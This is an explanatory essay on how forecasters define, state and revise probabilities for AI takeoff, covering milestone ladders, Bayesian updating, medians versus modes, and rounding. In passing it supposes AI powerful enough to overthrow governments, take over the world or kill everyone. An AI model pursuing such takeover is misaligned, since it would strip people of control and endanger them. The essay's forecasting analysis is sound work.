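# How individual researchers state and revise uncertain forecasts of AI takeoff

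## What is a takeoff forecast, and why is it so uncertain?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond human ability. A takeoff forecast gives probabilities for when that period will begin and how long it will last. No takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters rely on arguments, trends in current AI systems, and forecasting models they build themselves.

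The case for expecting a takeoff rests on a feedback loop. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Software can run in as many copies as the available chips allow, so an AI that could do those people's jobs might add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would first build a better AI researcher. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. Diminishing returns to extra research labor work against the loop, as do tasks that resist automation and hold up the rest. The early part of the loop is already visible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

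A timeline is a forecast of when a single milestone arrives. Takeoff speed is the time between two named milestones. People often conflate the two, and Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that this hides most of what they disagree about. The essay describes three futures with the same timeline, in which AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028. In the first, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of physical technology in weeks or months. In the second, the same change takes some years because the feedback loop driving progress also needs automated factories and chip plants. In the third, research speeds up modestly or continues at its old pace, and no takeoff follows.

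Timelines and takeoff speed may still be correlated. In the simulations behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), early milestones tend to go with fast takeoffs, partly because some of the same assumptions affect both. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who built the model, was not sure this was right, because a later takeoff would start with far more computing power available and might therefore be extremely fast.

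### Three ways to measure it

The model's builders, a group called the AI Futures Project, use a ladder of capability milestones. Four of them matter here:

- Automated Coder (AC): the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
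- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI matches or beats the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.
- Superintelligence (ASI): AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2025 model makes "much better" concrete as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Takeoff speed on this ladder is the time from one rung to another, usually from AC or SAR up to ASI.

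Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic test for takeoff speed in 2018. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, the test defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The test depends on the order of these doublings and doesn't measure how long takeoff lasts.

In 2023, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganising. A task that meets these conditions counts even if no one automates it.

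These measures can give conflicting results for the same future. The economic part of the following invented example uses some arithmetic from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year.

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, though few firms use it |
| 3 | AI produces about 1% as much as humans do |
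| 6 | AC |
| 6⅓ | SAR |
| 6⅔ | TED-AI; AI could readily do 100% of cognitive tasks |
| 7 | ASI; AI produces as much as humans do |
| 8 | AI produces three times as much as humans do |

Going from AC to ASI takes one year, which most people who use the ladder would call fast. By Davidson's measure, the takeoff lasts six years and eight months, more than double his own rough median of three years. If human production in year 7 is set at 100, total output rises from a little under 100 in year 3 to 200 in year 7 and about 400 in year 8. The four-year doubling is complete just as the first one-year doubling begins, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. AI Impacts also gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older labels, under which a fast takeoff takes minutes to days and a moderate one takes months or years, so the year from AC to ASI is moderate.

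A change in the law could change the result even if the AI systems in the table stayed the same. If governments barred AI from the wider economy until year 7, and output grew at 3% a year until then and doubled within the next twelve months, the takeoff would count as "fast" under Christiano's test, even though no AI system had become more capable any sooner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast-takeoff view, objected to the economic framing for a different reason. He thought it most likely that growth would stay around 5% a year until AI killed everyone. The output test can be applied to that future if the AI's conversion of the solar system counts as "output", but it misses what Yudkowsky was predicting. His objection seems fair. Christiano used yet another measure in November 2026, when he gave a one-in-three chance, absent any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful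 enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Timelines have the same problem. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people mean by "time until", including a given capability, an effect in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. Two forecasters who give different dates may have different events in mind.

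### Probabilities with nothing to count

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from counts of houses and past fires, but forecasters of AI takeoff have no past takeoffs to count. Researchers do look for partial precedents (AI Impacts searched the history of world output for some), but they still have to use their judgment to decide how much a past economic boom resembles a software feedback loop.

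A probability of takeoff is one person's degree of belief, or credence. A forecaster with a 30% credence that takeoff will last less than a year should think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does, assuming the dollar keeps its value. Two careful people can read the same evidence and hold different credences without either making an arithmetic mistake. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz had the same METR report and stayed somewhat below 50%.

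Computer models can obscure how much a forecast depends on judgment. The AI Futures model runs many simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from a range and recording when the milestones arrive. If 38% of the runs show some result, that figure is only the result's frequency among the runs, and it depends on the ranges the forecasters chose. They write that only some of the values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

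### Reading a lopsided distribution

A forecaster's credences about a length of time form a distribution. Suppose that somebody believes the following about the time from AC to ASI:

| Length of takeoff | Probability | Density (probability per year) | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 1–2 years | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 2–4 years | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 4–10 years | 30% | 5% | 90% |
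| 10–30 years | 10% | 0.5% | 100% |

Density is a row's probability divided by the number of years the row covers. The row for four to ten years has the most probability, but that probability is spread over six years, so any one of those years is fairly unlikely. Cumulative probability is the chance that takeoff is over by a given time.

The mode is the point of highest density, here between one and two years. Takeoff is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the median, which is also called the 50th percentile. Cumulative probability rises from 40% to 60% between two and four years, so the median is three years if probability is spread evenly within that row. The 10th percentile is about eight months, since the forecaster gives a 10% chance to anything shorter, and the 90th is ten years. Taking each row at its midpoint, the mean is a little over five years.

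The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution is right-skewed, meaning it has a long tail toward large values. The length of a takeoff can't be negative, but it can be very long. Forecasts of dates are skewed in a similar way. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC had its 10th percentile five years before the median and its 90th more than fifty years after it.

People have misunderstood forecasts by confusing the mode with the median. The AI Futures Project became known for AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* on AXRP, Lifland said the authors all saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one. It was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but his median had moved later by publication. A reader who took the title to mean "as likely as not by 2027" would have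 thought the team was more confident than it was.

Lifland also described a subtler problem with building a story from the most likely outcome of each month. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, such a story will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

### Changing a credence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a credence. It is easiest to use with odds. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4: one part for, four parts against. The rule is then

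posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds are those before the evidence, the posterior odds are those after it, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Say a forecaster gives 20% to a takeoff of under a year and 80% to a longer one. The forecaster then learns that AI's speed-up of coding has doubled in six months, and thinks this news had a 60% chance of appearing if takeoff will be short and a 20% chance if it will be longer. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

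Counting imaginary worlds gives the same answer. Out of 100 worlds, 20 have a short takeoff, and the news appears in 12 of those. The other 80 have a long takeoff, and the news appears in 16 of those. The news therefore appears in 28 worlds, and 12 of them, or about 43%, have a short takeoff.

How much news should change a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, not on how startling it is. News that is equally likely whether a hypothesis is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast. Takeoff speed is harder to forecast than a timeline in large part because fewer observations help distinguish between the possible answers. In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed several observations that would shift the expected date of AC, such as whether AI revenue quadrupled or only doubled in 2026. For takeoff speed, Kokotajlo expected little evidence either way within a year, and thought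 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than which values to put into the model.

### Parameters, form, and what nobody thought of

The most tractable of the problems is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the values to put into a model. Better measurement would reduce it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, includes a simple model of when AC will arrive, with three parameters: the present uplift in coding (the factor by which AI speeds up the work), the uplift at which AC arrives, and the time that "uplift minus one" takes to double. Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2x, 20x and five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait falls to 15 months.

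Uncertainty about the model's form is uncertainty about which equation to use. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, while in superexponential growth each takes less time than the one before. If every doubling takes six months, an exponential trend has doubled four times after 24 months. If the first takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the fourth comes after about 21 months, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. But after five years the exponential trend has grown about a thousandfold, while the superexponential one has reached infinity, because 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … adds up to 60 months. In the 2025 model, switching from superexponential to exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete moved Kokotajlo's date for AC from 2029 to 2034. A faster doubling time, in line with the most recent data, brought the exponential version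 back to 2030, so an error in a parameter can look like an error in form, or cancel one out.

Changing a model's form can also add a parameter that the old model lacked. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), another LessWrong post, splits the single measure of research judgment in the group's later model into two skills. The first is seeing which small-scale results will hold up at large scale. The second is seeing whether the quantity being tested corresponds to anything of real value, which is harder to check and so perhaps harder to train. In the revised model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve equally fast, which is close to the original model's date, and in February 2029 if the second skill improves at a sixth of the rate of the first.

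Forecasts can also be wrong because of factors that nobody has thought of. The model behind AI 2027 was built on the assumption that software progress doesn't get harder as it goes on. Its builders later wrote, "We didn't realize this implicit assumption." Until shortly before August 2026, their newer model also left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI whenever it finds a better algorithm. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely. They added that similar omissions might remain, and Lifland pushes his timelines somewhat later than the model's for that reason. The spread of the simulations doesn't account for such omissions, because it covers only the parameter values that the forecasters considered plausible and, if they wrote more than one set of equations, the differences between them.

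## How should a forecaster state an uncertain takeoff?

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened with the news that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, he now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

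Kokotajlo had moved to later dates, but by less than a reader of these stories would have thought. The old date of 2027 was a mode, not a median, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had added a note to *AI 2027* in November saying so. The newer dates were a third kind of number. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the group's website had at first displayed a single run of the new model, with every parameter set to Lifland's own median value. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all mistook the result for Kokotajlo's view and compared it with 2027.

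The change is smaller if we compare equivalent forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means TED-AI, went from 2028 to December 2030. His most likely year moved less, and Lifland put it at 2028 or 2029 on the AXRP podcast.

Some readers thought it misleading to build a scenario around the most likely year. One co-author replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles would do, as long as the authors were open about it. That seems right, since a scenario has to happen in some year. But the title included a single year, and although the original text stressed the authors' uncertainty in several places, they didn't post their note about modes and medians until more than seven months after publication.

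### What one number leaves out

Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI in early 2026 peaked in 2028. He gave only a 27% chance to its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, went from 2027 to some time after 2050. Divided up by US presidential terms, the same forecast looks like this:

| TED-AI arrives during | Kokotajlo's credence, early 2026 |
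|---|---|
| the present term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| the next term | 35% |
| the term after that | 13% |
| any later term | 24% |

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, used this forecast to argue against naming a single year. He thinks disagreement among experts calls for broad distributions. The median was four years away, and Ord expects almost everyone who hears "four years" to take it as roughly three to five. In his experience, most people also treat a named year as the time when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, many who heard of the scenario will conclude that the forecasters were wrong, even though Kokotajlo put most of his probability on later years.

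Ord prefers to state the 80% interval in words that a minister could repeat: TED-AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, and there is a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. For a general audience, he suggested the shorter statement that leading forecasters can't rule out TED-AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. One reader proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, since American universities already publish applicants' test scores in a similar way. Another doubted that most of their friends could follow three numbers.

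AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* summarises research showing that people who see a number together with its uncertainty become less confident in the number, as they should, but don't lose trust in its source. This should reassure forecasters who worry that they will lose their audience by admitting to so much doubt.

A range can also resolve some apparent disagreements. Suppose one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. Both are right under Ord's distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years.

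A forecaster should also give a range as well as a median for the length of a takeoff. On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years for the time from AC to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a bit more. Somebody who heard only the median would not know that Lifland gave about a one-in-five chance to a takeoff lasting more than a decade.

### Why two timelines don't give a takeoff speed

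In the same interview, Lifland's median dates were 2032 for AC and 2036 for superintelligence, four years apart, but his median takeoff was two years. His median dates for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported a similar pair of numbers in its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He started from "AI R&D parity", the point at which a leading AI company would be better off firing every human who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. His median dates for parity and TED-AI were about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them was around 1.75 years.

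Neither forecaster had made a mistake. Suppose that AC is some unknown wait away and that ASI follows after a further wait, the takeoff. Each wait lasts one, two or six years with equal chance, and the length of one has no bearing on the length of the other. There are nine equally likely combinations, with these total times until ASI:

| | Takeoff lasts 1 year | Takeoff lasts 2 years | Takeoff lasts 6 years |
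|---|---|---|---|
| **AC in 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **AC in 2 years** | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| **AC in 6 years** | 7 | 8 | 12 |

The median wait for AC is two years, and so is the median takeoff. The total waits for ASI, in order, are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median is seven years. The forecaster gives a two-in-three chance to a takeoff of two years or less, but subtracting the median AC date from the median ASI date would wrongly suggest that the forecaster expects a five-year takeoff.

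This happens because one long wait is enough to make the total long, and the chance that at least one of the two lasts six years is 5/9, which is more than half. Subtracting means gives the right answer, since each wait has a mean of three years and the total has a mean of six. But a forecaster who thinks that ASI might never arrive has no finite mean to report, and even without that possibility a few very late scenarios can dominate the mean. This leaves forecasters with medians, even though subtracting them can give the wrong answer.

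The same arithmetic explains how the number on the group's website could mislead even a reader who knew whose it was. In a model with only these two waits, ASI would be four years away if both took their median values, but the median of many simulated runs would be seven years. The arithmetic also suggests why step-by-step scenarios tend to finish early. One reader of *AI 2027* compared this to planning a project, in which the steps may add up to four months when the honest estimate for the whole is six, because the planner expects some delay but not at any particular step.

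Early arrival and fast takeoff may also go together, as they do in the AI Futures Project's simulations and in Greenblatt's opinion. If the example is changed so that the takeoff lasts as long as the wait for AC in half of cases, and is independent of it as before in the other half, the median wait for ASI falls to four years. Subtracting the medians now gives two years, which happens to be the correct median for takeoffs in general but is wrong for a takeoff that begins soon. If AC arrives in one year, the chance that the takeoff also lasts one year is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or two in three, so the median takeoff is one year. If AC takes six years, the median takeoff is six years.

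Greenblatt's 1.75 years assumes that parity arrives before 2035. The difference between 1.75 and 3.5 years is due partly to the skew and partly to this condition, which excludes the late arrivals that Greenblatt associates with slow takeoffs. If parity arrived in mid-2028, Greenblatt would expect an even shorter gap. To be clear about takeoff speed, a forecaster should therefore give a distribution for the length of the takeoff itself and state when the takeoff is assumed to start.

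### Milestone, condition and date

Small differences between milestones change the numbers. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of AI R&D parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps 26% for full automation, where firing all the human researchers would slow the work by only about 5%. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the "superhuman coder" was 2030. His later median of 2032 was for AC, an easier milestone, so his timeline had lengthened by more than the two years between those dates.

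Comparing forecasters is harder still. Cotra uses similar milestones, with medians of early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in production. Greenblatt's medians for the nearest equivalents were early 2031 and late 2034. These dates don't establish that Greenblatt expects a slower takeoff, because the gap between two medians isn't necessarily the median time between the milestones, and because Greenblatt's later milestone requires AI to match humans at winning wars as well as at running factories.

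A more exact definition can make a forecast easier to score but less useful for making decisions. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", loosely the point at which AI could take over the world if it wanted to and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. A critic objected that people will argue for years over whether AI has reached such a threshold. Ord answered that a crisp definition, such as AI able to replace 99% of the jobs now done remotely, leaves the forecaster worrying about the last 1%, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons unrelated to danger. The AI Futures Project's milestones fall between these two kinds of definition. No outsider could measure AC directly, but the question of which the company would rather lose is at least definite.

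A forecaster must also state what they assume about attempts to slow AI down. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled this. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. They have since agreed to forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt's forecasts mostly leave out aggressive policies to slow AI but include ordinary regulation, which Greenblatt thought might be a mistake.

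"Assuming no slowdown" can itself mean two things. Imagine 100 possible worlds. In 50 of them AI could get from AC to ASI within a year, and in 30 of those 50, governments see this coming and stop it. In the other 50 worlds progress is slower and governments leave it alone. The chance of a takeoff of under a year then has three answers:

- It is 20% with no assumption at all, because 20 of the 100 worlds have one.
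- It is 29% given that no government intervenes, because that leaves 70 worlds and 20 of them have one.
- It is 50% if governments had no power to intervene, because then all 50 of the fast worlds would have one.

The 29% is lower than the 50% because a government's inaction is evidence that there was little to act on. "As fast as is technically feasible" is closest to the 50%. Someone planning for what will actually happen needs the 20%, and can't get it from the 50% without also forecasting what governments will do.

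A forecaster should also state the date of the forecast. Kokotajlo's numbers from early 2026 were soon out of date, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. AXRP published its interview with Lifland in August but recorded it earlier, and Lifland warned during it that his real timelines might already be a bit shorter than the ones he was quoting.

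### Whose forecast is it?

A forecaster with a quantitative model has at least two forecasts to report: the distribution the model produces, and an all-things-considered forecast that adjusts for whatever the model leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland's all-things-considered median was about a year and a half later than the model's for AC, but a year and a half earlier for TED-AI. Lifland thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Together, the two adjustments shortened the gap between the medians by three years, so a journalist who copied both dates from the model would have reported a noticeably slower takeoff than Lifland expected.

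Forecasters also differ in how much they defer to each other. One commenter on Ord's argument gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and described these numbers as close to a personal view, before deferring to anyone. Taking account of other experts would make the distribution a bit wider, move the median later and raise the chance of very early arrival. The commenter published the personal view to avoid "deference cascades".

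In an invented example of a cascade, Ann, Ben and Cal each estimate the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. Ann reaches 60% from the evidence and publishes it. Ben reaches 20% from the evidence but respects Ann, so Ben publishes the midpoint, 40%. Cal also reaches 20%, sees that the two published forecasts average 50%, and publishes the midpoint, 35%. The three published forecasts average 45%, while the three original estimates average 33%. An outsider who averages the published forecasts will give Ann's estimate far more weight than the others because Ann published first.

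Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for "uplift minus one" than the surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that the doubling was slower. Someone who averaged all three forecasts would count that impression more than once. Deferring is often sensible when the aim is to be right, and Kokotajlo said he was doing it. But a reader who wants to combine forecasts needs to know what each forecaster thought before they talked.

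### Exact figures from an unsure forecaster

Greenblatt gives exact percentages but calls them unstable. A week's thought had changed them moderately, and Greenblatt expects to change them "a bunch" on further reflection. Greenblatt defends the precision in a footnote, expecting to forecast slightly worse if forced to round to the nearest 5% or 10%.

Both can be true, because they concern different things. Precision is how finely a forecaster states a credence. Resilience is how little the forecaster expects that credence to move with further thought or evidence. Let *p* be the present credence and *q* the credence that the forecaster would reach after another week of work. The forecaster can't predict *q*, but if *p* is a fair summary of what they think now, the values that *q* might take should average out to *p*. If they publish some number *r*, its expected squared distance from *q* is

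E[(r − q)²] = (r − p)² + Var(q),

where Var(q), the variance of *q*, measures how unstable the credence is. The forecaster is stuck with Var(q) whatever they publish. Rounding adds the other term. With a credence of 27% that typically moves by ten points, publishing 27% gives an expected squared error of 100, and publishing 30% gives 109. So rounding an unstable number makes it slightly worse and no more stable.

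Rounding to the nearest 10% can also hide which outcome a forecaster thinks is more likely. Greenblatt gives 30% for parity and 26% for full automation, and both would become 30%.

Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting on the Effective Altruism Forum, has argued for precise numbers in forecasts generally. He thinks a forecaster whose best guess is 37% should say 37%, however uncertain they are, and not "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely". People interpret words like "unlikely" very differently, and "roughly" gives no margin of error. Rounding errors also carry into later estimates. If a charity's analyst rounds a 12% risk of famine to 10%, every estimate that multiplies by that risk comes out a sixth too low.

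A forecaster who rounds a probability wants to convey that the number is shaky, and Lewis proposes saying so separately. One way is to predict one's own revisions, as in "12%, but with another five hours on this I'd expect to move by six points". Another is to guess what better forecasters would say, as in "12%, but a panel of excellent forecasters could be anywhere from 0% to 45%". This distinguishes cases that look the same when only the probability is given. For example, somebody might give 50% both to a coin landing heads and to its being before noon in a town they've never heard of. More research won't change the first probability, but a few seconds online would take the second to nearly 0% or 100%.

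For takeoff speed it matters which kind of further information the forecaster has in mind. If Kokotajlo is right that a year of news will reveal little, a credence could be resilient to news and still fragile under argument. A fairly complete statement might then read:

> As of December 2026, I think there is a 27% chance that ASI arrives less than a year after AC, if AC arrives before 2030 and nobody slows AI down. This is my own all-things-considered view, before deferring to other forecasters. I doubt next year's news will change the estimate much, but a good argument about the model could change it by 15 percentage points.

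Lewis's readers raised two objections. One was that ranges are better, because sometimes several numbers feel equally justified and a range is quicker to say. The other was that a man in a pub who hears "12.4%" will assume the speaker is an expert, since ordinary people don't quote decimals about things they know nothing about. Lewis's separate statement of resilience addresses this for anyone who hears the whole sentence, but a headline will have room only for the number. Lewis also grants that precision is sometimes unnecessary, as when telling a friend that you'll be back in about a quarter of an hour.

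### What rounding costs

Vague words have done harm in politics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount an example from the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

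The researchers then measured how much worse forecasts become when they are stated vaguely. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people had made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament paid for by US intelligence. The forecasts answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. To imitate vaguer language, the researchers divided the 0% to 100% scale into bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. Seven bins stood for a set of phrases like "unlikely" and "very likely", three for low, medium and high confidence, and two for the bare "we judge that", which means only that something is more likely than not. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

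They compared the forecasts before and after by their Brier scores, which measure squared error, so that lower is better. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. This is how much worse the score became on the median question:

| Number of bins | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
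| 3 | 3.6% | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 22.1% | 141.7% |

"Superforecasters" were the best 2% of participants each year. Their losses look very large partly because their scores were so good that a small added error was a large proportion of the total. Much of the loss also came from forecasts near 0% or 100%. In the seven-bin test, superforecasters' median loss was 32% for forecasts in the outermost bins but only about 4% for forecasts between 29% and 42%, the range where many credences about takeoff lie.

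The study gives good grounds for using numbers instead of words, but weaker grounds for using whole percentages. When forecasts were rounded into bins, the average superforecaster needed about eleven bins, each about nine percentage points wide, to avoid a detectable loss of accuracy. Most other participants needed fewer. Lewis replies that a loss too small to detect is still a loss, and that rounding could help only if people's real beliefs came in a few evenly spaced steps, which is hard to believe. I think the reply is sound, but it is an argument from principle that the tournament data neither confirm nor refute.

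Takeoff is also very different from the questions in the tournament, where participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Precision still improved accuracy at the longer horizons in the data, but Friedman and colleagues say plainly that they can't tell whether this holds for forecasts that look years ahead. Nobody knows whether a forecaster's 27% for a fast takeoff carries more information than "about a quarter". The case for writing 27% is that the extra precision does no harm, provided the forecaster also states how resilient the estimate is.

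### What critics mean by "overconfident"

Forecasters who publish exact numbers about takeoff can expect to hear that they are overconfident. Lifland, who posts on the forum LessWrong as elifland, noticed that people use the word for at least six different complaints. The examples here are invented:

| Complaint | Example about takeoff |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no probability is too far from 50% | "You give 97% to a takeoff of under five years. Nobody can know that." |
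| A probability is too high | "You give 20% to a takeoff of under a month. It should be 1%." |
| The estimate, or the forecaster's manner, is arrogant | "You give your own company a 60% chance of getting there first." |
| The forecaster won't change their mind | "You had no answer to my objection, and your number is the same as before." |
| Some part of a distribution is wrong | "You put half your probability below two years. It should be a tenth." |
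| The forecast strays too far from a base rate or from the experts | "Most economists expect nothing of the kind." |

Some of these complaints conflict. A critic who says that 20% should be 1% is asking the forecaster to move *further* from 50%, and so become more confident in the sense of the first complaint. Lifland finds complaints about distributions the most pernicious, because every distribution gives a low probability to some range. Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI was about as broad as a useful forecast can be, but it gave only 13% to the presidential term that begins in 2033. Anyone who thinks that term is the most likely could call him overconfident about it.

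Lifland worries that the word lets people score an easy point when they only mean that they would have given a different number. It's better to give that number. A critic who thinks the forecaster ignored the experts can say which experts, and the forecaster can say whether the published figure was meant to include their views. The complaint about stubbornness concerns resilience, which a probability doesn't show, because someone can say 50% and still refuse to consider any further argument.

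## What does committing to a number reveal, and what can it hide?

The forecast that AI will soon do most of the coding at AI companies is hard to dispute, because "soon" and "most" could mean many things. To give a date instead, the forecaster has to decide what would count as AI doing most of the coding, and how that would develop from today's situation. The date also has to fit with the forecaster's other numbers. A reader who doubts the date can then look for the step they reject.

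Making someone else's forecast precise enough to test takes a lot of work. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to restate this as a claim that events could prove true or false. Its author gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise and had also made predictions about the years before powerful AI. The author therefore had to work out what Anthropic meant by the term, and what would have to happen up to 2027 for the prediction to look likely, before explaining why they didn't expect it to come true.

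Committing to a number can also help forecasters notice their own mistakes. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Greenblatt had expected the horizon to be about 4 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's test tasks. In 2026 Greenblatt reported for Redwood Research that it seemed to be around 20 times longer, and that well over 100 times was plausible. If Greenblatt had only predicted that AI would do "better" on such tasks, that would have come true and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

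### Three guesses and an equation

The AI Futures Project's simple model of August 2026 is a good example, because the whole of it fits on one line:

months until AC = D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

Here U is the coding uplift today, A is the uplift at which AC arrives, and D is the number of months that "uplift minus one" takes to double. The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Kokotajlo's medians of 2x, 20x and five months give the 21-month wait already described, which ends in May 2028.

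The model wouldn't make sense without subtracting one from uplift, because an AI that makes no difference has an uplift of 1. Uplift minus one measures the extra work that AI makes possible. If uplift itself had doubled every five months, an uplift of 2x in August 2026 would have been 1x in March and 0.5x the previous October. AI would then have made programmers half as fast, which is implausible because they would presumably have stopped using it.

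Each of the three guesses rests on different evidence, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists what Kokotajlo had. A METR study had found a present uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, the average answer was 4x. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research as a whole, which would presumably mean more for coding alone. Kokotajlo settled on 2x and treated 1.04x as roughly the lowest possible value.

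The doubling time came mostly from Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x, then 4x seven months later. Uplift minus one had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. If it had arrived on trend, the same growth would have taken about a year, or 3.5 months per doubling. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

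The 20x estimate for AC had the least evidence behind it. The group's full model implied 32x, but the forecasters lowered that figure because the model didn't account for the possibility that AI might do some coding tasks less efficiently than humans.

Changing one guess at a time shows how much the result depends on each:

| What changes | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
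| Nothing (2x now, 20x at AC, doubling every 5 months) | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x now | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x now | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x now | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 32x at AC | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |

The required uplift is the guess with the least evidence, and it affects the forecast least. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, and even raising it to 100x would add only a year. Present uplift matters much more, especially at the low end. Starting from 1.04x instead of 2x adds nearly two years to the wait, because the calculation uses uplift minus one, which is 25 times as large at 2x as at 1.04x. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a 30% error in the doubling time produces a 30% error in the wait.

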